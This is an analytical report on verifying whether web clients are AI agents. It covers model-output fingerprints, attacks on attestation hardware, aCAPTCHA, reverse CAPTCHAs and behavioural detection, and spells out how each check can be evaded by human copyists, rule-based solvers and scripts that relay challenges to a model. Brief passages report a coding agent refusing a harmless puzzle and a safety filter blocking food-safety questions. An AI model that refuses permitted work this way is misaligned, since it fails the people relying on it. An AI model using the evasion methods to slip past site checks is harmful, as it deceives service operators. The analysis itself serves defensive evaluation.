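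*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that takes less computation. As the model writes, the provider records a compact fingerprint of some of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A verifier with a copy of the same model runs it over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. This is faster than generating the text because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. The verifier needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use the method for a model that a company keeps private.

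For the job board, either method could show that a named model produced the text of a bid. The typist could get around this by telling the model to repeat his bid word for word, so that the model really does produce the text even though he made all the decisions. If the proof also covers the prompt and the board can read it, the board can spot the instruction. But the operator might reasonably refuse to reveal a prompt that contains its pricing strategy, and the board couldn't then check for the instruction.

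### Physical attacks on the hardware

All attestation depends on the secrecy of the hardware's signing key. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke the protection of Intel and AMD server processors. In each case, the researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. The processors encrypt what they store in memory, but their encryption method lets someone with access to the memory connection learn from repeated patterns or return old data to the processor.

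The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks recovered attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program running outside a protected environment. TEE.fail also showed how to undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these features to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine.

That exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and wants to keep its data from other customers. It is a serious problem for the job board, which needs protection from the operator, who may own the machine. An operator with a forged report could claim to run the published bidding agent while the typist wrote the bids. The board could admit only agents running in the data centres of well-known cloud companies, where operators can't open the servers. It would then need the cloud company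 to confirm that the machine was there, and to take responsibility if that statement was false.

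## Tests that exclude humans by speed

A job board can set each client a task and time the answer if it doesn't want to rely on operators' word or on hardware they control. The board needs no keys or registry, because it judges only the answer and how long it took. Xu and colleagues designed a detailed test of this kind, aCAPTCHA, in March 2026. It sends the client a long technical text with a question about it and allows 15 seconds for the answer.

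### Three texts and three questions

aCAPTCHA tests the three capabilities, ⟨x, r, s⟩, by which Xu and colleagues define an agent: action, reasoning and persistent state. A client has to demonstrate all three within the time limit, τ. No test could cover every possible action or every kind of reasoning, so aCAPTCHA samples each capability with one sort of task. The client shows action by sending web requests, reasoning by answering questions about a text, and persistent state by using what it learned from earlier texts. Xu and colleagues claim only that a client that passes is an agent in this setting. They do not claim that it could control a robot, for example.

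The test uses reading because its designers could estimate how long it takes a person. They couldn't do the same for a general-knowledge quiz, because how quickly someone answers depends on what they already know. They also wanted a task that software can generate in quantity but that a program following fixed rules can't solve, unlike the puzzles in some earlier tests for agents.

A session has three rounds:

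1. The server sends a text and a question. The client works out the answer and submits it in a web request.
2. The server sends a second text that refers to the first indirectly, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". This text may contain new evidence that overturns the earlier conclusion.
3. The server sends a third text that refers to both of the others.

One wrong or late answer ends the session, and the client fails.

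A sample text for the first round describes five enzymes that gave unusual readings. For four of them, it gives a reason to disregard the reading, such as a fault in preparing the sample. The fifth, PFK1, deviated in three separate repeats. The text also includes an early automated report that flagged a different enzyme, to catch anyone who stops reading too soon. One question is which enzyme's deviation persisted. Another is what alert level the institute gave that enzyme, and the answer ("amber") is in a later section that doesn't name the enzyme.

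Xu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 20 sets of three texts in five technical fields, with three questions for each text. The server picks a set and one question per text, giving 20 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions. They argue that a large number of combinations makes it impractical to prepare answers in advance. But all 540 sessions draw on the same 180 questions, so someone who had collected these questions could look up the answers without reading the texts. The board would need many more texts than the prototype has, and Xu and colleagues advise retiring any that become known.

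### How long a person needs

A person has to read the text, decide on an answer and type it, one after the other. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum human time as

T ≥ L / R_read + T_decide + A / R_type.

L is the length of the text and A the length of the answer, both in tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). R_read is a reading speed of 5 tokens per second, R_type is a typing speed of 0.9 tokens per second, and T_decide is 0.35 seconds, the time for one simple decision. The texts average 682 tokens, and Xu and colleagues allow 10 tokens for the answer:

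682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 = 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds.

A person reading at this speed would need 148 seconds for each round, about ten times the 15-second limit. Three rounds would take 444 seconds, but the server ends every session after 120, so the person would run out of time during the first text.

Xu and colleagues call 148 seconds a strict lower bound, but they calculated it from average speeds. The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so many are faster than the speed used to calculate the bound. Xu and colleagues describe their typing speed, about 40 words per minute, as an expert's, but it is below the average of about 52 that *Observations on Typing from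 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports for 168,000 volunteers. The fastest tenth of those volunteers exceeded 78.

Someone who reads 300 words per minute and types 78 would need about 108 seconds for the average text, or 59 seconds for the shortest one, which has 352 tokens. Brysbaert also cites a review explaining why nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without understanding much less. At that speed, reading the average text would still take 31 seconds and the shortest 16. The test should therefore exclude anyone who reads the whole text unaided, although by a smaller margin than Xu and colleagues calculate.

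However, a person may not have to read the whole text. The question about the enzymes asks which deviation persisted, and the letters "persist" first appear in the sample text in the sentence that names PFK1. A person could read the question, search the page for those letters, read one sentence and type the answer in about 20 seconds at average reading and typing speeds. This is still too slow, but it is much closer to 15 seconds than to 148. Xu and colleagues instruct the model to use synonyms for important words so that searching won't work, but the model didn't do so here. The test's security depends on how well the model follows this instruction in every text.

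Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts rather than testing real people. They drew text lengths, reading speeds and thinking times at random from ranges they had chosen. The median attempt took about 250 seconds, and none came close to meeting the time limit. The chosen ranges guaranteed this result, because even the fastest possible reader needed 70 seconds to read the shortest text and at least another 6.5 seconds to reread and reason. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with real people would give the time limit a firmer basis.

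### The trial with one agent

Xu and colleagues tested only one client, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that had written the texts. They gave it the server's address and a plain-language description of the task, but no special software for the test. They recorded 47 rounds in 20 sessions. The median response time was 7.1 seconds, and in 18 of the sessions the agent responded within 15 seconds in every recorded round.

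The agent took longer than Xu and colleagues' formula predicts. They estimate a model's time as the time to process the text, plus 20 to 50 milliseconds for each token of the answer, plus the time to send the web request. For a ten-token answer, this comes to perhaps one or two seconds. The formula leaves out any reasoning the model writes before answering, and an agent may also have to call its model several times in a round, for instance to fetch the text and then to submit the answer. The median agent was still about 21 times faster than the 148-second estimate for people.

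A more serious problem is that 13 rounds are missing from the 60 that twenty complete sessions would have produced. Xu and colleagues explain that some sessions ended early because of wrong answers. Each of those sessions left at most two rounds unplayed, so at least seven must have ended before round three, unless the researchers lost some observations.

At most 13 of the 20 sessions (65%) can therefore have ended in a full pass. The 90% figure measures the agent's speed, not whether its answers were right. Only two sessions included a round that was too slow, so at least five of the other seven must have ended with a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent "completes the three-round protocol reliably".

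If 100 agents applied to the job board and did no better than this one, the board would reject at least 35 of them on the first attempt. Allowing two independent attempts would let in up to 88%, but it would also give applicants who aren't agents a second chance. Some of the wrong answers may have been the test's fault, because a model wrote the questions and the server accepts only an exact match with a stored answer, apart from differences such as capital letters. The board could correct any faulty questions.

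The trial provides some evidence of the test's completeness, though from a single agent. It provides none of soundness, because no person or script took part, although Xu and colleagues say that the trial validates both.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

The paper also offers a proof of soundness. It starts from an assumption about any client that lacks at least one of the three capabilities:

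Pr[the client answers correctly within τ] ≤ ε.

From this, Xu and colleagues derive a theorem about the same client:

Pr[the server accepts the client] ≤ ε.

The server accepts a client exactly when the client answers correctly within the time limit τ, so the assumption and the theorem describe the same event. In the proof, a solver gives its challenge to an attacker who can pass the test and submits the attacker's answer. If the attacker passes, the solver has solved the challenge. The proof is correct, but the solver only relays the challenge and the answer, so the theorem is no more certain than the assumption.

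Security proofs in cryptography often have a similar form but are still informative, because they assume the difficulty of a separate problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. For example, a proof might show that anyone who breaks a code could also factor very large numbers. The original CAPTCHA relied for its security on AI problems that researchers were already working on. In aCAPTCHA, the supposedly hard problem is the test itself, which nobody outside the project had a reason to attempt before.

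A more useful argument would derive ε from facts that can be checked independently, such as the limits on reading speed. The estimate of human time partly does this, but it covers only people who read the text and answer by themselves, while the theorem is meant to cover every client that isn't an agent.

The theorem's meaning also depends on how a client gets its score for each capability. If an inspector could establish the score without using the test, a non-agent might pass, and a trial could measure how often that happens. But Xu and colleagues classify a client by what it demonstrates to the verifier. Apart from lucky guesses, every client that passes then counts as an agent, so no trial could find a non-agent that passes. Even a copyist, who pastes text into a chatbot and carries its answers back, would count as an agent after passing.

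### A person with a chatbot

Xu and colleagues argue that a person involved at any step will make the whole chain too slow. Their estimate supports this only if the person reads the text, which takes 136 of the 148 seconds. Someone who just copies the text to a model doesn't need to read it.

His part consists of routine computer work, and designers of software have long had a way of estimating how long that takes. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, describes how to list a user's actions and add up a standard time for each. An average office user needs 0.28 seconds per keystroke, with the control key counted separately, and 1.1 seconds to point at something with the mouse. A routine mental step, such as finding an item on the screen, takes 1.2 seconds. If the copyist has the test and the chatbot open in two windows, one round might go like this:

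| Step | Actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the text has arrived | One mental step | 1.2 |
| Select everything and copy it | 4 keystrokes | 1.1 |
| Switch to the chatbot, paste and submit | 5 keystrokes | 1.4 |
| Read the chatbot's short answer | One mental step | 1.2 |
| Switch back and click on the answer box | 2 keystrokes, a click, and moving a hand to the mouse and back | 2.7 |
| Type "amber" and press Enter | 6 keystrokes | 1.7 |
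| Total, without the model's time | | 9.3 |

This leaves 5.7 seconds for the model. In October 2026, Xu and Li asked eight language models questions about reports of around 820 words and recorded median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Seven of the eight had medians under 5.7 seconds. With a model that takes two seconds, the copyist would finish a round in 11.3 seconds, with almost four seconds left.

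These response times are only an indication of what he could achieve. Xu and Li used different questions and called the models directly from a program, whereas a chatbot's website may add delays. On the other hand, their reports were longer than the texts in aCAPTCHA, which average about 510 words.

The copyist would also have to complete three rounds without a mistake. Kieras notes that inexperienced users stop to check the result of each step. Five such checks would add six seconds and put the copyist over the limit, so a beginner would probably fail, though a practised user might pass. The second and third rounds test memory, but they are no harder for him than the first because the earlier texts are still in the chatbot's conversation. He could also save time with a small program that sends copied text to a model and puts the reply in the answer box.

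Xu and colleagues anticipate this, arguing that if a person and a model together finish in time, the model must have handled the task from end to end and is therefore an agent. That doesn't describe the copyist, who performs every action himself while the model only produces text. They also concede that a person with fast enough tools would score ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ and pass.

This concession relies on the capability reading of "agent", under which the board correctly admits a person who quickly copies a model's answers. Admitting that person is also correct on the participation reading, because a model produced the answers, but it is a mistake on the autonomy reading, because a human directed every action. A board that promised its members a market without people, and relied only on the time limit to keep them out, would have let one in.

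The typist could do the same for one test and then go back to writing bids by hand, because aCAPTCHA checks a client only at admission. Xu and colleagues say that passing doesn't establish a lasting identity and that services should combine the test with ordinary credentials. A credential would connect later bids to the account that passed, but it wouldn't show that the same kind of participant was still using it. The board could repeat the test at unannounced times, so the typist would have to keep his chatbot available. Each repeat would also interrupt every genuine agent and make its operator pay for about 2,000 tokens of reading.

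Xu and colleagues also suggest that agents could test each other without a central server. Their instructions tell an agent how to write a text, check the answer with a separate call to a model, and time the other party. Each agent chooses its own time limit, which is 30 seconds in their example. That would leave a copyist more than 20 seconds for the model, which is enough for a slow one. He might not even need his own model, since he could forward the question to any agent that answers such questions for strangers who claim to be verifying it.

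### Slow agents and slow connections

A time limit strict enough to stop a copyist may also stop many agents. An agent's speed depends on its model, how much reasoning its operator has told it to do, and the computers that run the model. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports a May 2026 comparison of several companies running the same model, Kimi K2.6. The chip maker Cerebras delivered a 500-token response in 5.6 seconds, about 57 times faster than the slowest company. Digital Today adds that the input was 10,000 tokens long and that the official Kimi service took 163.7 seconds.

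aCAPTCHA's texts are much shorter than 10,000 tokens, so all of these services would answer its questions sooner. But two operators with identical agents could still get different results because one of them paid for faster computers. Xu and colleagues accept that the test may reject agents with smaller models or slower providers.

They found that limits between 16 and 89 seconds would admit over 95% of the agent's sessions and under 5% of simulated human attempts. Like the earlier 90%, these percentages are based only on speed. The trial's 15-second limit is just below this range. The board could admit many slower agents by choosing 60 seconds. It could also use longer texts, which take people much longer to read but add little to a model's time. An average reader would need over half an hour for 10,000 tokens, so even the official Kimi service would finish much sooner.

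Both changes help the copyist. A 60-second limit would give him about 50 seconds to wait for a model, and he can copy 10,000 tokens with the same four keystrokes as 682. The board can make the test harder for people who read the text and easier for slow agents, but copyists would also get any extra time it allows for slow agents.

Distance is a smaller source of delay, and aCAPTCHA corrects for it. The server estimates how long a message takes to travel to the client and back, and subtracts this from each response time. Xu and colleagues say they measure the travel time from the opening exchange of the network connection, because clients could more easily fake a delay in a later message. But their pseudocode calculates it as the time between accepting the connection and receiving the first request. If the server works that way, a client could connect, wait 20 seconds before sending anything,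 and then have 35 seconds for each round. The board could prevent this by subtracting no more than a second or so.

The correction covers only the connection between the board and the client. Most agents also call a model on another company's servers, perhaps several times in a round, and the board can't measure those delays. The same agent may therefore fail in the afternoon, when the model service is busy, and pass at night.

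### What happens as models get faster

Xu and colleagues expect the test to become more reliable over time, because models are getting faster and people are not. This would be an advantage over traditional CAPTCHAs, which weakened as AI improved. Models have become faster. Willison (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200 tokens per second, and that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, was running the small model Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000. At those speeds, a 500-token response takes less than half a second.

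The argument holds for people who read the text themselves. Their time stays the same while the agents' time falls, so the board can lower the limit or leave a wider margin. But the copyist uses the same models as the agents. If his model's time drops from five seconds to half a second, his total drops from 14.3 seconds to 9.8, and he can comfortably meet a limit that he used to meet narrowly.

The board could respond by lowering the limit to a time such as five seconds, which would be too short for the copyist's 9.3 seconds of handling. But the agent's median time in the March 2026 trial was 7.1 seconds, so a five-second limit would have rejected it in most rounds. The board could lower the limit this far only if the slowest agents it wants to admit also had faster models.

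The copyist can also reduce the time he adds by having a program do all the copying. If he only looks at the answer and presses a key to approve it, he adds one mental step and one keystroke, or about 1.5 seconds. That is less than the difference in response time between a fast model and a slow one, so the board can't tell from the response time whether a person approved the answer.

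## Tests that exclude scripts by requiring a language model

A time limit doesn't keep out the timed script, which can respond faster than any agent. To exclude it, the job board has to set a task that fixed rules can't solve. Several developers have built "reverse CAPTCHAs", tests meant to admit AI agents and keep people out, but many of these use puzzles that scripts solve best.

### Puzzles that any program can solve

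Pechnicki's *Why I Built a CAPTCHA That Only Bots Can Solve* describes imrobot, a test that gives the client a random string and a list of operations to carry out on it. Suppose the string is "lobster", and the client has to reverse it and then move every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Reversing gives "retsbol", and the shift gives "ergfoby". A person could do this on paper in a minute or two, and a program could do it with a couple of lines of code and no language model.

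*Clawptcha* requires either prime factors within five seconds or a SHA-256 hash within half a second. *BOTCHA* requires five such hashes in half a second. By default it also includes three questions intended for language models, but a website can choose to use only the hashes. The project also provides a library that solves its challenges automatically, so a developer could get a script through the test without writing a solver.

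Xu and colleagues reviewed five projects that use such puzzles and point out that passing one proves only that the client is automated. One of the projects, Agent Captcha, describes the calculation in ordinary language, so the client must read before it can compute. But the operations are still fixed, and Xu and colleagues argue that a script with a simple parser could pick them out of the text.

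### Moltbook's lobster problems

Moltbook's puzzle depends more on reading. When an agent submits a post or comment, the server can reply with a short arithmetic problem in garbled text, usually about lobsters, and it hides the post until the agent answers. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on the site for a week. The agents had five minutes to answer each problem to two decimal places and risked suspension after ten failures.

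An example comes from Elyan Labs (2026), in *moltbook-verify*, the documentation of a program that solves these problems. The text says that a lobster "muLtIpLiEs" its dominance, that its first claw is "tWeNtY tHrEe NeWtOnS" and that its second is "fIvE nEwToNs". Stray punctuation and spaces break up some of the words. The client can solve it in four steps:

1. Remove the punctuation and put everything in lower case.
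2. Find the number words, which are "twenty three" and "five".
3. Find the word that names the operation, which is "multiplies".
4. Calculate 23 × 5 = 115 and submit "115.00".

Multiplying one force by another makes no physical sense here, which might make a careful reader hesitate but doesn't affect a script that looks for the word "multiplies". Wilson and colleagues even gave their agents written instructions for much the same procedure.

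At least three developers have published rule-based solvers. The one from Elyan Labs collapses repeated letters, rejoins split words and corrects about forty common distortions. Elyan Labs reports a success rate of roughly 70% over more than 120 comments by five agents. If every miss were a wrong answer, an account would reach ten failures after about 33 comments on average. However, the solver gives no answer when it can't parse a problem, which leaves the comment hidden but doesn't count as a failure.

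Clawofaron's solver, described in *Building a CAPTCHA Solver for Obfuscated Math*, matches each letter of a number word to one or more copies of that letter, so it reads "twweennttyy" as "twenty". The solver needed five corrections in one day. At one stage it allowed for a misspelled letter, which made it read "right" as "eight". The third program, *Moltbook Verification Solver*, is a ready-made add-on for OpenClaw agents.

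Elyan Labs says that anyone can read the garbled text and solve the problem in seconds, while a small language model running on its owner's computer "chokes on this". The garbling splits words into fragments that such a model doesn't recognise. If that is right, a human typist can pass the test, a timed script using a free download passes about 70% of the time, and some genuine agents fail.

Moltbook's challenge may also have excluded one of the site's best-known members. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), Moltbook briefly suspended an account called eudaemon_0 for failing the challenge, then reinstated it. The account had written 6,224 comments in eleven days, many of them about trust between agents, so it was very probably run by a program with a language model. *Autoreflection* notes that a security pattern eudaemon_0 had described would prevent an agent from answering a challenge that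 arrives in the site's own content. More generally, an agent taught to ignore instructions from strangers may ignore the challenge too.

An agent can pass the test without using its language model. *Moltbook API Client*, a package for connecting agents to Moltbook, first applies its own rules to solve the problem and gives it to the agent only if they fail.

### Puzzles in several languages

Browser Use, a company that makes software for controlling browsers with AI, tried a harder version for its sign-up process. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the server randomly picked a type of maths problem, a set of numbers and a language. It wrote the numbers as words in that language and then garbled the whole text.

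In one example, the numbers are in Toki Pona, an invented language with very few number words. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118 ≈ 98.31 miles.

A solver for these puzzles would need a list of number words for each language and a formula for each type of problem. That is more work than Moltbook's puzzle requires, but somebody only has to do it once. One reader of the forum Hacker News worked through a puzzle with Chinese numerals by hand, with a little help from an agent. Another reported that Claude Code refused the task as an apparent breach of its usage policy, and a third said the model Gemma 4 went into an endless loop.

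In the Hacker News thread *Prove you are a robot*, lukasec replied on Browser Use's behalf that people who use a model to get through the test are "not a problem". The company wanted to stop scripts from collecting free API keys in bulk. This is the participation reading of "is it an agent?", under which such a person may pass.

### Questions about randomly chosen facts

The challenge in Proof-of-Agentness, which Xu and Li based on the same reading, doesn't garble anything. The client receives a long report in plain English and a question about it, and the difficulty lies in connecting facts that are scattered through the text. The server produces each challenge as follows:

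1. In advance, a language model writes a library of templates, which are long passages with gaps for names and values. Each template has its own questions, and each question comes with a small function, f, that computes the answer.
2. For a new challenge, the server chooses names and values at random. Together they form the "world state", W.
3. The server fills the gaps in a template and a question to produce a report, R, and a question, q. It computes the correct answer directly from the facts: a* = f(W).
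4. The client receives R and q, but not W or f, and sends back an answer.
5. The server checks this against a list of accepted answers, ignoring differences such as capital letters.

The server does not need its own language model for steps 2 to 5. Assembling a challenge and checking the answer took about a third of a millisecond on a laptop-class processor, so a busy service could do both often.

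One challenge in the trial is a 624-word laboratory report on six substances. The question is "Between GABA-A and CXCR4, which had a higher IC50?" GABA-A and CXCR4 are receptors, and IC50 is the concentration at which a substance blocks half of some biological activity. The function compares the values in the world state, 0.14 for GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4, and selects the larger, so the answer is CXCR4.

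The report first gives a measurement other than IC50 for the two receptors, 1.58 for GABA-A and 0.74 for CXCR4, and gives their IC50 values three paragraphs later. A script that took the first number after each name would choose GABA-A and fail. But a slightly better script would pass by searching for a sentence that contains the receptor's name, then "IC50", then a number, because the report gives both IC50 values in that form.

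### Why the templates have to stay secret

A script that has the template can be even simpler. It can use the fixed text to find each gap, read off the values, and apply the function that belongs to the question. The server also has to keep the random seed secret, because anyone with both the library and the seed could compute the answer without opening the report.

Keeping the library secret is difficult because every challenge reveals part of it. Xu and Li's library has 40 templates, 208 names and 291 questions, and the 100 questions in their trial used 35 of the templates. Somebody who requested 100 challenges would therefore see most of the templates, even without answering any. Comparing two reports from the same template shows which words change, and an attacker could use a language model once to write rules for reading such reports.

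Xu and Li recommend replacing the library periodically. How often it needs replacing depends on how many challenges an attacker can collect, and a popular service would hand out thousands. The service could have a model write new templates every day, but it would then have to check that the new questions are sound.

### Eight models and two scripts

Xu and Li put the same 100 questions to eight language models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash answered every question correctly, and the weakest model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, got 85 right. The models gave 772 correct answers out of 800, or 96.5%. The failures include badly formatted answers as well as wrong ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed four questions, two of them because a safety filter blocked questions about food safety.

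A challenge used 1,647 tokens on average, more than 90% of them for reading the instructions and the report. Most of the eight models tested were their makers' cheaper versions, which suggests that an agent wouldn't need an expensive model to pass. The trial didn't include the very small models that struggle on Moltbook.

Two scripts attempted the same questions. Nearest Text finds the part of the report that shares the most words with the question and picks a nearby answer, which was right 21% of the time. Shallow Relation uses fixed patterns to extract names, measurements and values, then looks them up or compares them. It got 4% right.

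These scores are weak evidence of how well the test resists scripts. Of the 100 questions, 20 asked the client to compare two named things, so a script that picked one of the two names at random would get about ten of those right. Shallow Relation got fewer than that right across all 100 questions. Both scripts were simple, and the test's designers wrote them and had nothing to gain by beating the test. Moltbook's puzzle would also have looked fairly safe if people had tried only two quick scripts on it.

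A trial with two scripts can show that ε, the highest pass rate for any non-agent, is at least 21% for a single question, but it can't show that a determined programmer couldn't write a script that reaches 70%. Xu and Li suggest running simple solvers on each new challenge and discarding the ones they get right. This would remove only the easiest questions, those that the service's own solvers can answer.

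### Asking three questions instead of one

A board could reduce scripts' chances of passing by requiring several correct answers in a row. A client that answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, passes three in a row with probability p³. The last line of the table is for a hypothetical script that does as well on these questions as Elyan Labs' solver does on Moltbook's.

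| Client | One question | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest Text, the better script | 21% | 0.9% |
| Average model | 96.5% | 90% |
| Weakest model | 85% | 61% |
| Hypothetical better script | 70% | 34% |

In the earlier example, 10,000 clients apply to the board and 100 of them are agents. If the agents do as well as the average model and all the other clients use Nearest Text, the board admits about 90 agents and 92 scripts. If the other clients use the better script, it admits about 3,400 scripts.

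Assuming independence favors the agents. A model that formats its answers badly will probably do so all three times, and a safety filter that blocks one question on food safety may block the next. More attempts would help such agents, but they would help scripts more. At 0.9% per attempt, Nearest Text needs about 108 attempts on average to pass, which takes about a second of computing at three milliseconds per question. The board therefore has to limit attempts and stop operators from opening new accounts to get around the limit.

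### Scripts that borrow a model

Even if the board overcomes all this and nobody can pass without a language model, the timed script can still relay each challenge to a model. Xu and Li's own trial worked in much the same way. They sent the questions to the models from a program instead of testing complete agents, and all 772 correct answers came from this setup.

A pass is still accurate evidence that a model took part in the check, because a model read the report and produced the answer. But the model only answered a question about receptors, and the script can go back to sending its stored bid as soon as it gains access to the board.

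The cost of the model then hardly matters. If one check admits a client for 1,000 operations, the script's 1,647 tokens work out at 1.6 tokens per operation. In general, a check that uses T tokens and covers m operations costs

T / m tokens per operation.

A service can raise this figure by making m smaller. Xu and Li recommend restricting each pass to one client and particular operations, with an expiry time and a limit on use. BOTCHA is less strict, since a client that passes receives a one-hour token that it can renew without solving another puzzle.

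Frequent checks also cost honest agents more. Suppose the bidding agent uses 5,000 tokens to read a listing and write a bid. Checking every bid would increase its bill by about a third, while checking every hundredth bid would add 0.3%. Each check costs the same for the script, but the script doesn't use the 5,000 tokens, so sending junk remains much cheaper than reading listings and writing real bids. Moltbook sets its puzzles for individual posts, which would be frequent enough to make borrowing a model costly, but a rule-based solver avoids that cost in most cases.

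### Paying to get past a test

Ordinary CAPTCHAs have the same weakness. Xu and Li compare a script that borrows a model to a bot operator who sends CAPTCHAs to a solving service. The worker is a real human, as the test requires, but never uses the website.

Getting past CAPTCHAs has since become a routine feature of commercial software. According to Browserbase's *CAPTCHA Solving*, the company's remote browsers solve supported CAPTCHAs by default, in up to 30 seconds. Browserbase tells customers to use this only where website owners authorise it. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* presents Halligan, a program that solves many kinds of visual CAPTCHA using a model that can interpret images. Earlier solvers each handled only one kind. CAPTCHAs can still slow bots down and make them more expensive to run, but websites can't rely on them to keep bots out.

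A service can raise clients' costs without testing for a language model. Proof-of-work schemes, which researchers proposed in the early 1990s as a defence against junk mail, make the client's computer solve a problem that takes a lot of calculation but is easy to check. A server can require the solution before it commits any resources to the client. *cap*, a current alternative to CAPTCHAs, has the visitor's browser do this work in the background.

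Proof-of-work has practical advantages over a reading test. The service can adjust the difficulty precisely, it has no templates to keep secret, and a correct solution proves that somebody did the work. However, any script can do the work, so a solution is not evidence of a language model. The work also takes longer on an old phone than on a spammer's server, whereas a reading test takes about the same time for everyone who uses the same model.

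### When the added cost deters abuse

Both kinds of test deter an abuser who cares about money if passing costs more than the abuse brings in. Let c be the cost of one pass, m the number of operations it covers, and v the average earnings from one junk operation. Abuse loses money when

c / m > v.

Suppose a pass costs a tenth of a cent and the timed script earns one cent for every thousand junk bids. The script loses money if a pass covers fewer than 100 bids. If a pass covers 1,000, the operator spends a tenth of a cent to earn a cent. Either limit would hardly affect an agent that makes five careful bids a day.

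The test is therefore most useful against abuse that depends on huge numbers of operations that each earn almost nothing. It is least useful where a single success is valuable, since a fraudster hoping to win a $500 contract will pay for a model on every bid. Xu and Li likewise say the test's practical value depends on whether it changes the economics of large-scale abuse without burdening ordinary agents too much. They didn't measure what abusers earn or what they would pay for a pass.

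One advantage of Browser Use's sign-up puzzle was that each pass produced only one free API key, so an abuser who wanted a thousand keys had to pay for a thousand passes. A Browser Use employee in the Hacker News thread described the puzzle as a kind of proof of computing effort. Another participant asked what would stop someone who used to write simple scripts from calling a language model a thousand times instead. The puzzle wouldn't prevent this if a free key was worth more than the tokens needed to get it.

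Browser Use retired the experiment in August 2026. Its users now create a key themselves and give it to their agent, or the agent pays through x402, a system that lets software pay for web requests. BOTCHA also sells its tokens through x402, for $0.001 each, with no puzzle to solve. Charging a price lets a service set c directly instead of guessing what an attacker pays for a model, but payment isn't evidence that the client has a model.

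## Recognising agents from traffic and behaviour

A job board that doesn't want to interrupt its clients with puzzles can examine the traces they leave while using the site. Li's study of Moltbook used a single measurement, the regularity of an account's posts. Commercial bot detection combines many measurements.

### What a site can observe

The board can collect evidence at several stages of a visit:

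- **Internet address.** This shows roughly where a request came from, and whether that was a data centre or a home connection.
- **TLS handshake.** To open an encrypted connection, a client lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Different software sends different lists, and a method called JA4 condenses each list into a short fingerprint.
- **HTTP headers.** These accompany every request and give details such as the browser's name, its version and the user's language.
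- **Browser properties.** JavaScript code in the page can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores.
- **Behaviour.** The same code can record mouse movements, key presses, scrolling and the time between them.

The last two require a client that opens the page in a browser. A bidding agent that uses the board's programming interface only sends requests, so it has no mouse movements or fonts to record. Services built for agents often offer such interfaces, so they may have the least evidence to work with.

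A person who copies a bid from a chatbot moves the mouse and types like anyone else, so his behaviour gives no hint that a chatbot wrote it.

### From traces to a probability

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. In the second half of their Proof-of-Agentness study, Xu and Li summarise each visit as 40 numbers, such as the count of scrolls and the typical gap between requests. The simplest classifier they tried, logistic regression, multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

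z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled visits. Suppose the board told agents from scripts using only x, the median gap between requests in seconds, and training produced z = x − 2. The median gap was 3.2 seconds for Xu and Li's agents and 0.4 seconds for their scripts. A client with a 3.2-second gap would get a 77% probability of being an agent, and one with a 0.4-second gap would get 17%. But a script that waited 3.2 seconds between requests would also get 77%, and Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because it is so easy to change.

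They propose an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100, which is normally the probability multiplied by 100. The site sets a minimum score for each operation and can challenge a client that scores below it. A client that passes a challenge or presents a verified declaration gets 100, so a script that signed its requests with an agent's key would get 100 however it behaved.

### Agents and people

Much of the recent research tries to tell agents from people. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Manus, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

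The results are F1 scores. For a class such as Manus, F1 combines precision (the share of "Manus" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of Manus visits that get the label). A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser properties alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1 with both.

Behavioural detection worked so well because the agents did little to imitate people. None moved the mouse between clicks, so the pointer jumped to its target. The agents that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

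When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser properties brought the score back above 0.93.

The FP-Agent study also tested Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks, whereas FP-Agent recognised all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had trained on about 800 visits by each of these agents to the same website, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed mainly at crawlers and have to work on any site. Blocking Manus probably took little detection, because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots.

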